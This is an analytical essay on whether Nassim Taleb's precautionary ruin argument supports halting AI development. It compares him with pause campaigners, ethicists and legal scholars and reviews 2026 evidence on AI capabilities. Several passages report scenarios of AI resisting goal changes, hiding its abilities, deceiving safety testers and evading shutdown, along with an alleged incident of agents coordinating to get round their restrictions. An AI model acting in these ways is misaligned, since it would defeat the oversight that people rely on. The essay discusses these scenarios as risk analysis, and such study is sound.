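Taleb seems to have said very little else about AI and catastrophe. The subject could easily have come up in his conversation with Ferriss, which appeared in September 2023. That March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May leading AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Taleb and the journalist Scott Patterson explained the precautionary principle to Ferriss at length, using pandemics, the climate, modified crops and nuclear power as examples, but none of the three men applied it to AI. Later in the conversation, Taleb recalled telling an investor in a language-model start-up, who planned to sell within a few years, that it was a trap. Nobody asked Taleb about AI and precaution, so his silence is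 weak evidence of what he thought.

A passage in *The Black Swan* (2007) bears on Taleb's complaint that self-improving AI is speculation. He imagined a Stone Age thinker who has to predict the future in a report for the tribe's chief planner. The thinker would need to foresee the wheel, but anyone who can describe a wheel already knows how to build one. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) set this passage beside a recent remark by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She called it purely speculative that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, because nobody can say what operations they would have to carry out. Häggström objected that her argument would also have ruled out past inventions, since nobody could have given their specifications in advance. Taleb's example therefore supports his claim that talk of self-improving AI is speculative,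 but it is also a reason not to conclude that what nobody can yet describe will not happen.

Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported on 15 September 2026 that fears of AI wiping out humanity had been surging for a week. Taleb is not known to have responded, or to have commented at any time on the open letters or a pause. According to press reports, he discussed AI as an investment when he spoke to Bloomberg that October. He posts often on X and gives long interviews, so he may have made a remark that the news coverage missed.

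Taleb has shown no sign of changing his mind, but his last known answer is more than two years old. He based it partly on what AI could do in 2024 and made the rest conditional on what AI might do later, so it is a poor guide to what he would say now.

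## How AI safety writers and pause campaigners use the ruin argument

Taleb sees no reason yet to stop AI, but many of the people who want to stop it reason about AI much as he reasons about genetically modified crops. If they cite him as an authority on risk, they have to explain why he disagrees with them about AI. They don't have to explain this if they only use similar reasoning, because the strength of their argument depends on its premises, not on who else accepts them.

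Most of the writers below who treat AI as a possible cause of extinction share Taleb's reasoning without relying on him. His name and vocabulary appear more among engineers and lawyers, who use his ideas about rare events to make AI more reliable or better regulated and do not call for a halt to its development.

### Campaigners who want a halt

The lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy explicitly apply the precautionary principle to AI in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Nautilus, 2023). They take the principle to require positive proof of safety before anyone deploys a new technology. This is close to the rule in the 2014 paper, though they do not mention Taleb.

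Hunt and Yampolskiy believe that nobody can supply such proof for superintelligence. To control a superintelligent system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both. Engineers cannot explain why today's models make particular decisions, and predicting exactly how a superintelligence would pursue a goal would take a mind as capable as the machine's. Hunt and Yampolskiy concede that software, and even mathematical proof, never gives people complete confidence, but with stakes this high they refuse to accept "only probabilistic confidence". No complex software could meet that standard, which is stricter than the near-certainty Taleb and his co-authors ask for.

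In 2023 the two men concluded that the world should pause and think. That fits badly with the rest of their argument, because more thinking will not help if nobody can control superintelligence even in principle. Yampolskiy has since drawn the more consistent conclusion. "A pause is not enough," he told Nate Hagens on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026. "It has to be a permanent ban." His ban would cover only general superintelligence, so companies could still train systems for a single job, such as predicting how proteins fold. For anyone convinced that nobody will ever show a technology to be safe, a rule that bars it until somebody does is a permanent ban.

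Yampolskiy compared controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable it becomes and whoever attacks it. This resembles Taleb's argument about repeated exposure, but Taleb's argument applies only to ruinous mistakes, and software makes many mistakes that people correct. Yampolskiy replied that people can correct mistakes only while they have enough power to do so. He said that nobody has made a perfectly safe human either, but a group can restrain one of its members because humans are about equally strong and clever. In his view, no group could restrain something far more intelligent than all of humanity.

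Yampolskiy's case therefore depends almost entirely on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If he is right about that, the ruin argument adds little, because hardly anyone would knowingly build a machine certain to escape control. When Hagens suggested that humanity needed to start applying the precautionary principle, and had not been good at it, Yampolskiy simply agreed, and neither man mentioned Taleb.

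PauseAI, a campaign that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for a less permanent restriction. Its published proposal calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Developers would bear the burden of proof and could resume training once they had met that condition.

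Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who runs PauseAI US, gave a version of the argument that applies even if catastrophe is unlikely. In *An evolutionary biologist makes the case for pausing AI*, a talk that Berkeley Talks (2026) released in February, she said that AI could cripple civilisation or cause extinction, and that "the possibility of this alone is reason enough" to pursue a pause. She opened with the "Radium Girls", early twentieth-century factory workers who painted watch dials with luminous paint. Their employers told them to sharpen the brushes with their lips, and many later developed cancer and severe jaw damage. She then turned to risks that AI might bring, from the automated assembly of bioweapons to disruption of the social and environmental systems that people need to survive.

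The radium case shows why waiting for proof of harm can be a mistake, but it is not a case of ruin. Radium injured the people who handled it, and the harm did not spread from them to anyone else, so under the 2014 paper it would call for strict ordinary regulation. Her sentence about extinction is much closer to Taleb's argument. Like Taleb on modified crops, she treats the possibility of ruin as enough to justify precaution, and no benefit could outweigh it.

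### The same reasoning from other starting points

Other writers have reached similar conclusions from gambling theory, ordinary safety practice, ethics and international law. Some of their arguments support halting AI development, while others support much weaker measures.

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used gambling theory to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had pointed out that the activists who fought nuclear power felt sure they were saving the world but ended up prolonging its dependence on fossil fuels. Alexander accepted that society has often been too cautious about technology, which he considered a great bet overall. But he argued that a sensible gambler never stakes everything, even on a great bet, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything.

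John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published the rule behind this in 1956. If a bet doubles the stake with probability *q* and otherwise loses it, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction 2*q* − 1 of one's wealth, which is a fifth when the chance of winning is 60%. A gambler who instead stakes everything ten times in a row at those odds ends up, on average, with about 6.2 times the starting sum, but goes broke in 99.4% of cases. The average comes entirely from the other 0.6%, in which the gambler wins all ten bets and multiplies the money by 1,024.

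Kelly's rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so no possible gain can compensate for even a small chance of losing everything. The infinite loss in the 2014 paper has the same effect. Taleb's remark to Walker that one should divide a stake among ten horses in proportion to each one's chance of winning is another case of Kelly's rule. Alexander's argument and Taleb's are therefore similar, and they share a weakness. A gambler who valued every dollar equally would stake everything each time, and would be right by that standard. Both arguments assume that total loss is uniquely bad, which has to be argued separately, though it is easier to accept for human extinction than for a gambler's bankruptcy.

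In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His argument does not assume infinite harm. Price, a former academic director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was objecting to a *Nature* editorial that had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

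Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the firm that made the booster rockets had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even that limit is lenient when measured by expected deaths. NASA's target implied 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. With eight billion lives at stake, the risk would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion to keep expected deaths that low.

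Price also speaks of an asymmetric burden of proof, but he puts it on whoever wants to dismiss the risk from public discussion, whereas Taleb and Elmore put it on whoever wants to act. He compares the criminal courts, which require more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. He asks for institutions able to weigh the warnings and for attention to present and future harms together, but not for a halt. Someone could use his numbers to argue for one, since a 10% risk of extinction would be a million times his upper limit, but he does not estimate the risk himself. He does not cite Taleb.

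Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who used Taleb's passage about the wheel in 2026, had made a fuller moral case the year before without citing Taleb. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The taxi's passengers know the odds, but nobody has reliable odds for AI. A useful model would bring far greater benefits than five saved minutes, but the possible loss is eight billion lives instead of four, and the people at risk have not been asked, as the taxi's passengers were.

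Häggström thinks some risks of extinction are small enough to accept. He notes that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War, and he would not object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰. A risk of one in a million implies 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously, but he declines to call it impermissible on that calculation alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He borrows from Aaronson the idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his lies far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also thinks developers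 should have to prove that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for its successor and for every rival's model. By the survival formula, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 such releases. Häggström independently reaches the 2014 paper's objection to treating risks as one-off. Both versions rely on the assumption that later releases are no safer than earlier ones.

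*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to take precautions against AI risk. It starts from the Rio Declaration of 1992, whose wording is weaker than Taleb's, and argues that the precautionary principle now also covers public health and dangerous technology in general, and can require states to act, not just permit them to. In 2011, for instance, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The paper argues that the right to life strengthens the duty. The United Nations committee that oversees that right expects states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, and in a case against Australia it considered rises in sea level 10 to 15 years ahead. On this reading, a government must regulate the companies developing AI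 on its territory even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof, as Taleb wants, does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read a reversed burden into a treaty about a river. They still think it logical to reverse the burden for AI, because developers hold most of the information about their products. On costs, they cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts it when nobody can assign a probability to a potential catastrophe. In such cases, Sunstein would have regulators choose the cheapest effective measure without first proving that its benefits exceed its costs. A halt might be that measure, but someone would have to show that no cheaper one works.

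### Black swans as a problem for engineers and regulators

Taleb's influence is easier to trace in technical research. Engineers adopted his term "black swan", meaning a rare, unexpected event with major consequences, because machine-learning systems learn from past data and tend to fail on events missing from it.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors made it a research problem to build AI systems that can endure unusual and extreme events. To show how hard this is, they point to self-driving models, which still fail in rare road conditions despite training on huge amounts of driving data. They argue that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and Covid showed how badly groups of people cope with such events. They propose testing systems on black swans and on situations unlike any the systems have encountered.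 Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, treats black swans and other tail events as part of safety engineering.

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) cites Taleb and amends his account. Its hypothesis is that black swans, usually attributed to a changing world, can also arise in an unchanging one when people misjudge how likely an event is or how much it matters. More data and larger models would not remove such surprises if the misjudgement were built into what the system learned.

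The legal scholar Noam Kolt does something similar for regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. He argues that lawmakers focus on immediate harms, such as biased lending, and neglect rare harms to society as a whole, as governments neglected pandemics before Covid. He expects markets to neglect these harms too, because companies do not pay for damage spread thinly across a society. He proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of principles for writing rules that anticipate such harms.

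None of this work implies that AI development should stop, because Taleb's precautionary principle applies only when the harm is systemic as well as fat-tailed. When a self-driving car misreads an unfamiliar junction, the damage is confined to that junction, and engineers can study the crash and retrain the model. An interest in black swans also does not show how much someone fears AI. Hendrycks, who borrowed from Taleb to make AI systems sturdier, runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement does not derive that risk from a theory of ruin.

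### The case for a halt, premise by premise

None of these writers makes the full argument for a halt in Taleb's terms. The version in the table combines the 2014 paper with the strongest points from the works above.

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Nobody should take an action with a suspected risk of systemic and irreversible harm until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe. | 2014 paper |
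| Human extinction is such a harm. | 2014 paper |
| AI companies could succeed in building superintelligence. | Added |
| People could lose control of it, and its goals could conflict with their survival. | Added |
| Once lost, control could not be regained, and the harm would not stay local. | Added, using the paper's test |
| No existing method can show with near-certainty that such a system is safe. | Partly in the paper |
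| The danger starts during development, before any public release. | Added |

Companies should therefore stop trying to build superintelligence until somebody can show that it is safe. This conclusion does not apply to narrow systems, which Yampolskiy also exempts, so it meets Taleb's demand that anyone proposing a precautionary rule also state what it does not cover.

The argument depends mostly on the added premises about superintelligence and control. Häggström argues that superintelligence is possible by assuming that evolution did not bring human minds anywhere near the limit of intelligence, and that thinking is information processing, which does not need a biological brain. He considers the timing much more open to dispute. Yampolskiy expects recursive self-improvement to begin around 2027.

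Druzin and colleagues repeat the usual argument, which they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal, so even a system with an apparently harmless goal could come into conflict with the people who set it. They say catastrophe requires both bad goals and a loss of control. People can correct a system with bad goals if they still control it. If they lose control of a system whose goals suit them, they survive but give up their say over the future.

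Campaigners also answer Taleb's remark that one can shut down a computer. Hunt and Yampolskiy point out that an advanced system would run as many copies in data centres, so nobody would know what to unplug. Druzin and colleagues add that it might hide its abilities until it was safe from interference, or that power grids and banks might come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster. Legislators have taken the worry seriously. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely.

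The 2014 paper questions whether controlled experiments can reveal everything a complex system might do. AI adds a further problem because a model, unlike a crop, may recognise that it is being tested. Häggström argues that tests of a model's dangerous abilities work only if the model does not deceive the testers, which is one of the things the tests are meant to establish. The testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. Yampolskiy also warns that "at the test time, it may be too late". He took a 2026 incident at OpenAI as confirmation. By his account, thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to get round their restrictions before anybody noticed.

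The case differs most clearly from Taleb's position in claiming that danger begins during development, since Taleb exempts research. Without that claim, the argument would support a ban only on releasing superintelligence, and companies could keep building it privately.

The rule applies to suspected risks, but the paper does not say how strong a suspicion has to be. Campaigners and their allies rely on expert testimony to show that the suspicion is strong enough. Price's first rule for novel dangers is to listen to the experts, and he names as one of them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose textbook on AI is standard. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Russell still believes unregulated development could, at worst, lead to human extinction. Expert opinion is a reasonable way to tell a serious suspicion from a fantasy, but relying on it is awkward for anyone who also wants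 Taleb as an ally, since he distrusts experts' forecasts.

### When the stated odds make the rule unnecessary

Much of the public argument for a halt relies on estimates of how likely disaster is instead of this reasoning. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew millions of people into a debate that specialists had been having for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described leading researchers as routinely putting the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Häggström's estimate is in double digits, and he cites a range of 10 to 25% that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave in 2023. PauseAI lists such figures on its website.

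Others describe extinction as nearly certain. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares said yes, if people build it soon with anything like present methods. Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction above 99%, but he told Hagens that this figure is not a measurement. It "just represents the impossibility" of control, just as someone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would say zero. Hunt and Yampolskiy likewise describe a game of Russian roulette with a live round "in almost every chamber", instead of the usual one in six.

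At odds like these, no special rule for ruin is needed. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which is enough to reject the risk on ordinary cost-benefit grounds unless the benefits are immense, and perhaps even then. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, because that would prevent 80 million expected deaths.

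The ruin argument matters when the odds are low or when nobody can state them. Elmore's appeal to possibility alone is one example. Druzin and colleagues give another, writing that most experts who give such warnings do not claim a high probability, only that nobody can rule the danger out.

The two arguments are open to different objections. Someone who relies on a 10% estimate has to defend that number, which is a judgement because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. It is also the product of several judgements. For catastrophe to happen, three steps might be needed: companies build superintelligence, they lose control of it, and its goals then prove deadly. If a person gives each step a 50% chance, the result is 12.5%, but if they give each step a 10% chance, it is 0.1%. Someone who relies on ruin avoids the dispute over numbers but has to show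 that the risk is genuine and that no benefit could justify it.

Campaigners often use both arguments together, which makes it hard to see which one they depend on. One test is whether they would still want a halt if they believed the risk was one in a million. Elmore's words suggest that she would, while Häggström leaves the question open. Aaronson would not, since he would accept a risk of up to 2% for the sake of what AI might bring, including protection from other dangers. But if he believed the figures of 10% or more that researchers now quote, his limit would no longer give him a reason to let development continue.

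## Taleb's co-authors and the case for precaution without superintelligence

Taleb and the campaigners who want a halt mostly disagree about what AI might become. A third position is that AI warrants precaution even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Of Taleb's co-authors on the 2014 paper, the philosopher Rupert Read takes this position most clearly. He is an emeritus professor at the University of East Anglia and co-directs the Climate Majority Project, a campaign group.

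On 24 September 2024, four days after Walker published his interview with Taleb, Read gave an online keynote at a University of Vienna conference on AI and the environment. In the abstract for the talk, *What is to be done?*, he calls it "very doubtful" that people will create a genuine machine superintelligence, but he thinks that what he calls "Stupid AI" could "quite easily destroy or at least massively diminish humanity".

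### Why Read doubts superintelligence but fears AI

Read gives philosophical and ecological grounds for his doubt. He argues on philosophical grounds that AI systems have less purpose of their own than an amoeba, so nothing built so far deserves to be called intelligent. He does not explain the ecological grounds in the abstract, but they are probably the ones in his earlier article. *The Rise of the Robot* (2016) argues that robots and "energy-hungry super-computers" need more metal, plastic and energy than the planet can keep supplying. Read guessed that the number of robots would peak within about 20 years if societies chose to consume less, and within about 50 if they didn't and the climate broke down.

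Neither ground rules out superintelligence. Scarce materials would limit how many machines people can run, but companies might build a very capable one before the limits took hold. A system with no purpose of its own could still outperform people at mental tasks, and AI has become much better at such tasks since 2024. But Read's case for precaution doesn't depend on his being right about superintelligence.

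In 2016 Read told the "clever people" who worried about a robot apocalypse to worry instead about climate change, geo-engineering and genetic engineering. Taleb gave Walker much the same advice eight years later. By then Read had added AI to his list of dangers, though he still thought people exaggerated the risk of AI consciously causing a crisis.

He argues that AI is dangerous because it isn't intelligent. In his view, language models have no grasp of the world they describe and are not aligned with human aims. He calls AI "stupid" because he thinks it lacks understanding, but he grants that it has "fantastic and accelerating digital power". The distinction between understanding and power matters for his examples. An unreliable system is more likely to raise a false alarm about a missile attack, but a system that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous only if its advice works.

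### How unintelligent AI could do systemic harm

Read's abstract lists disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and dangerous synthetic biology, but it doesn't explain how each would spread. All four could be systemic in the 2014 paper's sense even if no AI system had goals or escaped human control.

Disinformation spreads from person to person, so a modest improvement in persuasion can turn a local rumour into a mass belief. If each person who believes a false story convinces 0.9 others on average, the story dies out after reaching about ten people. If AI raises that figure to 1.1, by making the story more persuasive or tailoring it to each reader, the story keeps spreading, and the fiftieth round alone reaches about 117 people on average. Read fears a "reign of deep-fake terror", made worse by fakes aimed at individuals. The wider danger is that people who no longer trust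 any source can't agree on what is going wrong elsewhere.

A nuclear war could start from a single mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. AI could produce more such alarms, forge a leader's orders, or leave officers less time to think. After one launch, alliances and retaliation plans could bring in other countries, and smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests in countries that took no part.

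Read's earlier work helps most with the route through financial collapse. *Are some risks just too big to take?*, a University of East Anglia page about his research, blames the 2008 crash on how similar the world's markets had become, as well as how dependent they were on one another. AI could make them more similar. If ten banks each have a 5% chance of wrongly dumping their shares on a given day, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on the same model, it could be as high as 5%. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to bring down the market.

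Synthetic biology is the easiest case to explain, because a pathogen multiplies by itself. AI would only have to give someone the help they need to design or make one.

Read describes AI as an accelerator of the "polycrisis", meaning several crises that make one another worse. He counts environmental damage among them, and AI adds to it by using so much energy. In the survival formula, an accelerator raises the yearly chance of ruin from existing dangers. If AI doubled that chance from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of surviving a century would fall from 61% to 37%. Nobody knows the real figures. The formula fits an accelerator better than it fits a single leap to superintelligence, because an accelerator adds to the risk every year.

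He also thinks people worry too little about those who gain money and power from AI, which is why he calls AI a "self-accelerating" catalyst. For example, companies could spend their profits on more AI and on lobbying against regulation, which would bring them more profit. This loop resembles recursive self-improvement, but it works through people and money, so it doesn't require smarter AI.

Read's last worry is that AI will slowly wear away the quality of human relationships. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, has a similar concern about thinking. In *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), a podcast episode from The Generalist, he argued that language models threaten people sooner than the usual extinction scenarios do, by weakening their mental abilities. Like a contaminant in everybody's water, this kind of harm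 would be widespread but not contagious. It could be very serious, but it's harder to see how it would lead to ruin.

### What Read wants done

Read calls it insane that the world leaves AI largely unregulated, and he wants policy and political opposition to change that. He does not specify in his abstract which rules he favours or whether companies should stop developing AI. The conference's organisers, Bossert, Coeckelbergh and Möck, reported in *Healing a world in crisis* (2024) only that he was more sceptical of AI in general and called for more radical changes than the more optimistic speakers did.

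Read is also looking past regulation. He speaks of "transformative" adaptation and a "relocalised future", and of a civilisation that might emerge from the present one or, failing that, from its ashes. This follows from his work on precaution, though it sounds remote from AI. *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* proposes a second-order version of the precautionary principle, under which people should live so that they seldom need to invoke it. A town that grows much of its own food is less exposed to a financial crash on another continent, whatever caused the crash. But it is more exposed to a bad local harvest, because boundaries that protect people from spreading shocks also cut them off from help.

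His earlier writing suggests more immediate measures, though he did not propose them for AI. The University of East Anglia's page says that people who want to create exotic financial products should have to show that the products are safe. By the same reasoning, a bank that wanted to hand its trading to a language model would have to show that a failure would not spread beyond the bank. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business* (2016), add that precaution can require action, such as funding research or adopting a safer technology.

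### The other co-authors and the open letters

Read's co-authors Yaneer Bar-Yam, Raphael Douady and Joseph Norman have said little or nothing in public about AI risk, so none of them can fairly be counted on either side. Bar-Yam taught on a five-day course called "AI and Beyond" at his New England Complex Systems Institute, according to Complexity Digest's *The integration of human artificial intelligence* (2018), but what he told the students is unknown. Stephen Wolfram, from whom Taleb later took his account of language models, also taught on the course. Douady has made no known statement on the subject, and Norman's view is not established.

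The open letters on AI give little evidence of where Taleb and his four co-authors stand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a six-month pause, eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) gives the first 830 or so names, which include Häggström, Price and Yampolskiy but none of the five. Any of the five could have signed later. They are also absent from the initial signatories in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list of people who backed a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, including Elmore, Alexander and Aaronson. It is unknown whether any of the five signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures.

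A signature would not reveal much anyway. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although he did not expect AI to cause extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had agreed with the comparison and should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". Someone with Read's views could also have signed the pause letter, because it warns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that outsmart people. The 2025 statement would suit Read less well, since it asks for a ban on something he doubts anyone can build.

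### What Taleb's conclusion still needs

If Read is right about even one of his routes, AI might cause ruin without superintelligence, so doubt about superintelligence is not enough to show that AI needs no precaution. The computer scientist Cal Newport also separates the two questions in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can build superintelligence but thinks the attempt can do damage.

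Taleb's objections to Walker mostly concern machines that act for themselves. They do not apply to a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, and shutting down the computer afterwards would not stop the pathogen. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna argue more generally that AI's risks come from how technology and society interact, so one can't judge them by the technology alone.

Taleb would defend his conclusion better by denying that AI significantly raises the risk of accidental nuclear war and pandemics than by calling Read's routes too far-fetched. Read himself wants precaution only for real possibilities, not for every threat that is logically possible. But accidental nuclear war and pandemics are real possibilities, and Taleb worries about pandemics more than about anything else.

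He could also say that precautions belong where the ruin would occur. Governments can guard missiles, laboratories and banks directly, whatever tools people use to attack them. A rule that required proof of safety for every technology that makes a catastrophe more likely would cover electricity and air travel, and the non-naive precautionary principle would lose the limits on its scope that Taleb values. I think this is the best objection to Read's argument as it stands.

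Read could answer that the 2014 paper recommends removing whatever contributes to a threat of ruin before adding new defences, and that limiting a shared cause of several dangers may be easier than guarding against each separately.

### Whether people could correct the harm

Another reply is that the harm would be systemic but not permanent. All of Read's routes depend on human institutions. Somebody has to believe the forgery, authorise the launch, sell the shares or make the pathogen, and at each step other people could intervene. The 2014 rule requires the harm to be irreversible, and a disaster that "massively diminished" humanity might not be if the survivors could rebuild.

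The reply works well for finance. The 2008 crash spread around the world, but governments and central banks rescued the banks, and economies recovered, though slowly and with great hardship for many people. The University of East Anglia's page describes the financial system as having come extremely close to ruin, which implies that it avoided it. Disinformation may be correctable too. Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the organisers of the Vienna conference, has written a book on AI and democracy in which he rejects "doom-thinking" and proposes ways for citizens to participate more in government.

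It works less well for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, where people have to catch the mistake before the harm begins. So far people have caught the nuclear mistakes in time, as Petrov did. But AI could cause more mistakes and make people worse at catching them. Suppose institutions now stop 99% of dangerous mistakes. If AI doubled the number of mistakes and cut the share stopped to 98%, four times as many would get through. Disinformation matters most here, because officials who can't tell a real message from a forged one are less able to correct other mistakes.

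Read's argument is therefore strongest where AI could help start something that nobody can stop. It most directly supports narrow precautions, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and preventing models from helping people make pathogens. Justifying a general halt to AI development would require a further argument, either that these precautions would fail or that AI makes too many dangers worse to deal with one at a time.

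## Whether the dispute is about what AI can do

Taleb and the safety writers agree that ordinary benefits do not justify a risk of ruin. The simplest explanation of their conflict is that they disagree only about the facts of AI. In that case, Taleb's position depends on factual premises that evidence can overturn. Four of them matter most in his 2024 interview with Walker: language models do not produce original insight, AI has yet to show that it can automate AI research, robots are too clumsy to take over the world, and people can switch a computer off. Even if he was right about all four in 2024, he may be wrong now.

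### Original insight

Taleb held that a language model reflects what people already think, so it could produce a new idea only by mistake. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions that specialists had failed to answer for years.

On 18 October OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025.

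Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the models reached something new by getting every step right, not through a lucky mistake. Actual mistakes set OpenAI back in another batch of mathematical results, which it had released on 6 October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. It revised fourteen others on the same day.

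Taleb's account fails here because it describes only pretraining, the first stage of training. A model in this stage learns to predict text, and what it writes does lean towards what people usually write. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. It rewards results, so a correct answer that nobody has written before can score higher than a familiar wrong one. "Reasoning models", which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, were only just appearing when Taleb spoke to Walker.

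Even the first stage may do more than Taleb thought. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), also describes modern AI as a predictor trained on a very large body of text, but he regards better prediction as the source of its intelligence. A model predicting the next line of an unfamiliar proof will do better if it can follow the proof.

Automatic checking also makes rare successes useful. By the survival formula, a model with one chance in 10,000 of finding a valid new proof on each independent try has a 99% chance of finding at least one in about 46,000 tries. Nobody would read that many failures, but a proof checker can discard them. This should appeal to Taleb, who, as Walker recalled in the interview, has written in favour of investors keeping most of their money safe and spreading the rest over many small speculative bets, where one big win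 pays for the failures.

The best reply on Taleb's behalf is that people had already posed the conjecture and a computer could recognise a correct answer. Choosing a question worth asking, or recognising a good idea when nothing can check it, is a different skill. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which included tasks of this kind. The models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

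Even this weakness may be shrinking. When OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they complained about the agents' judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

So the evidence has refuted Taleb's premise as a general claim. It may still hold in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good idea from a bad one, such as business, where Taleb found his own examples.

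### Automating AI research

Taleb wanted to see whether AI could automate AI research, and AI companies have since begun to publish measurements.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task with no human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

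OpenAI itself warned that the rise in the success rate does not measure improvement in the AI alone, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so as they learn what the agents are good at, the success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve.

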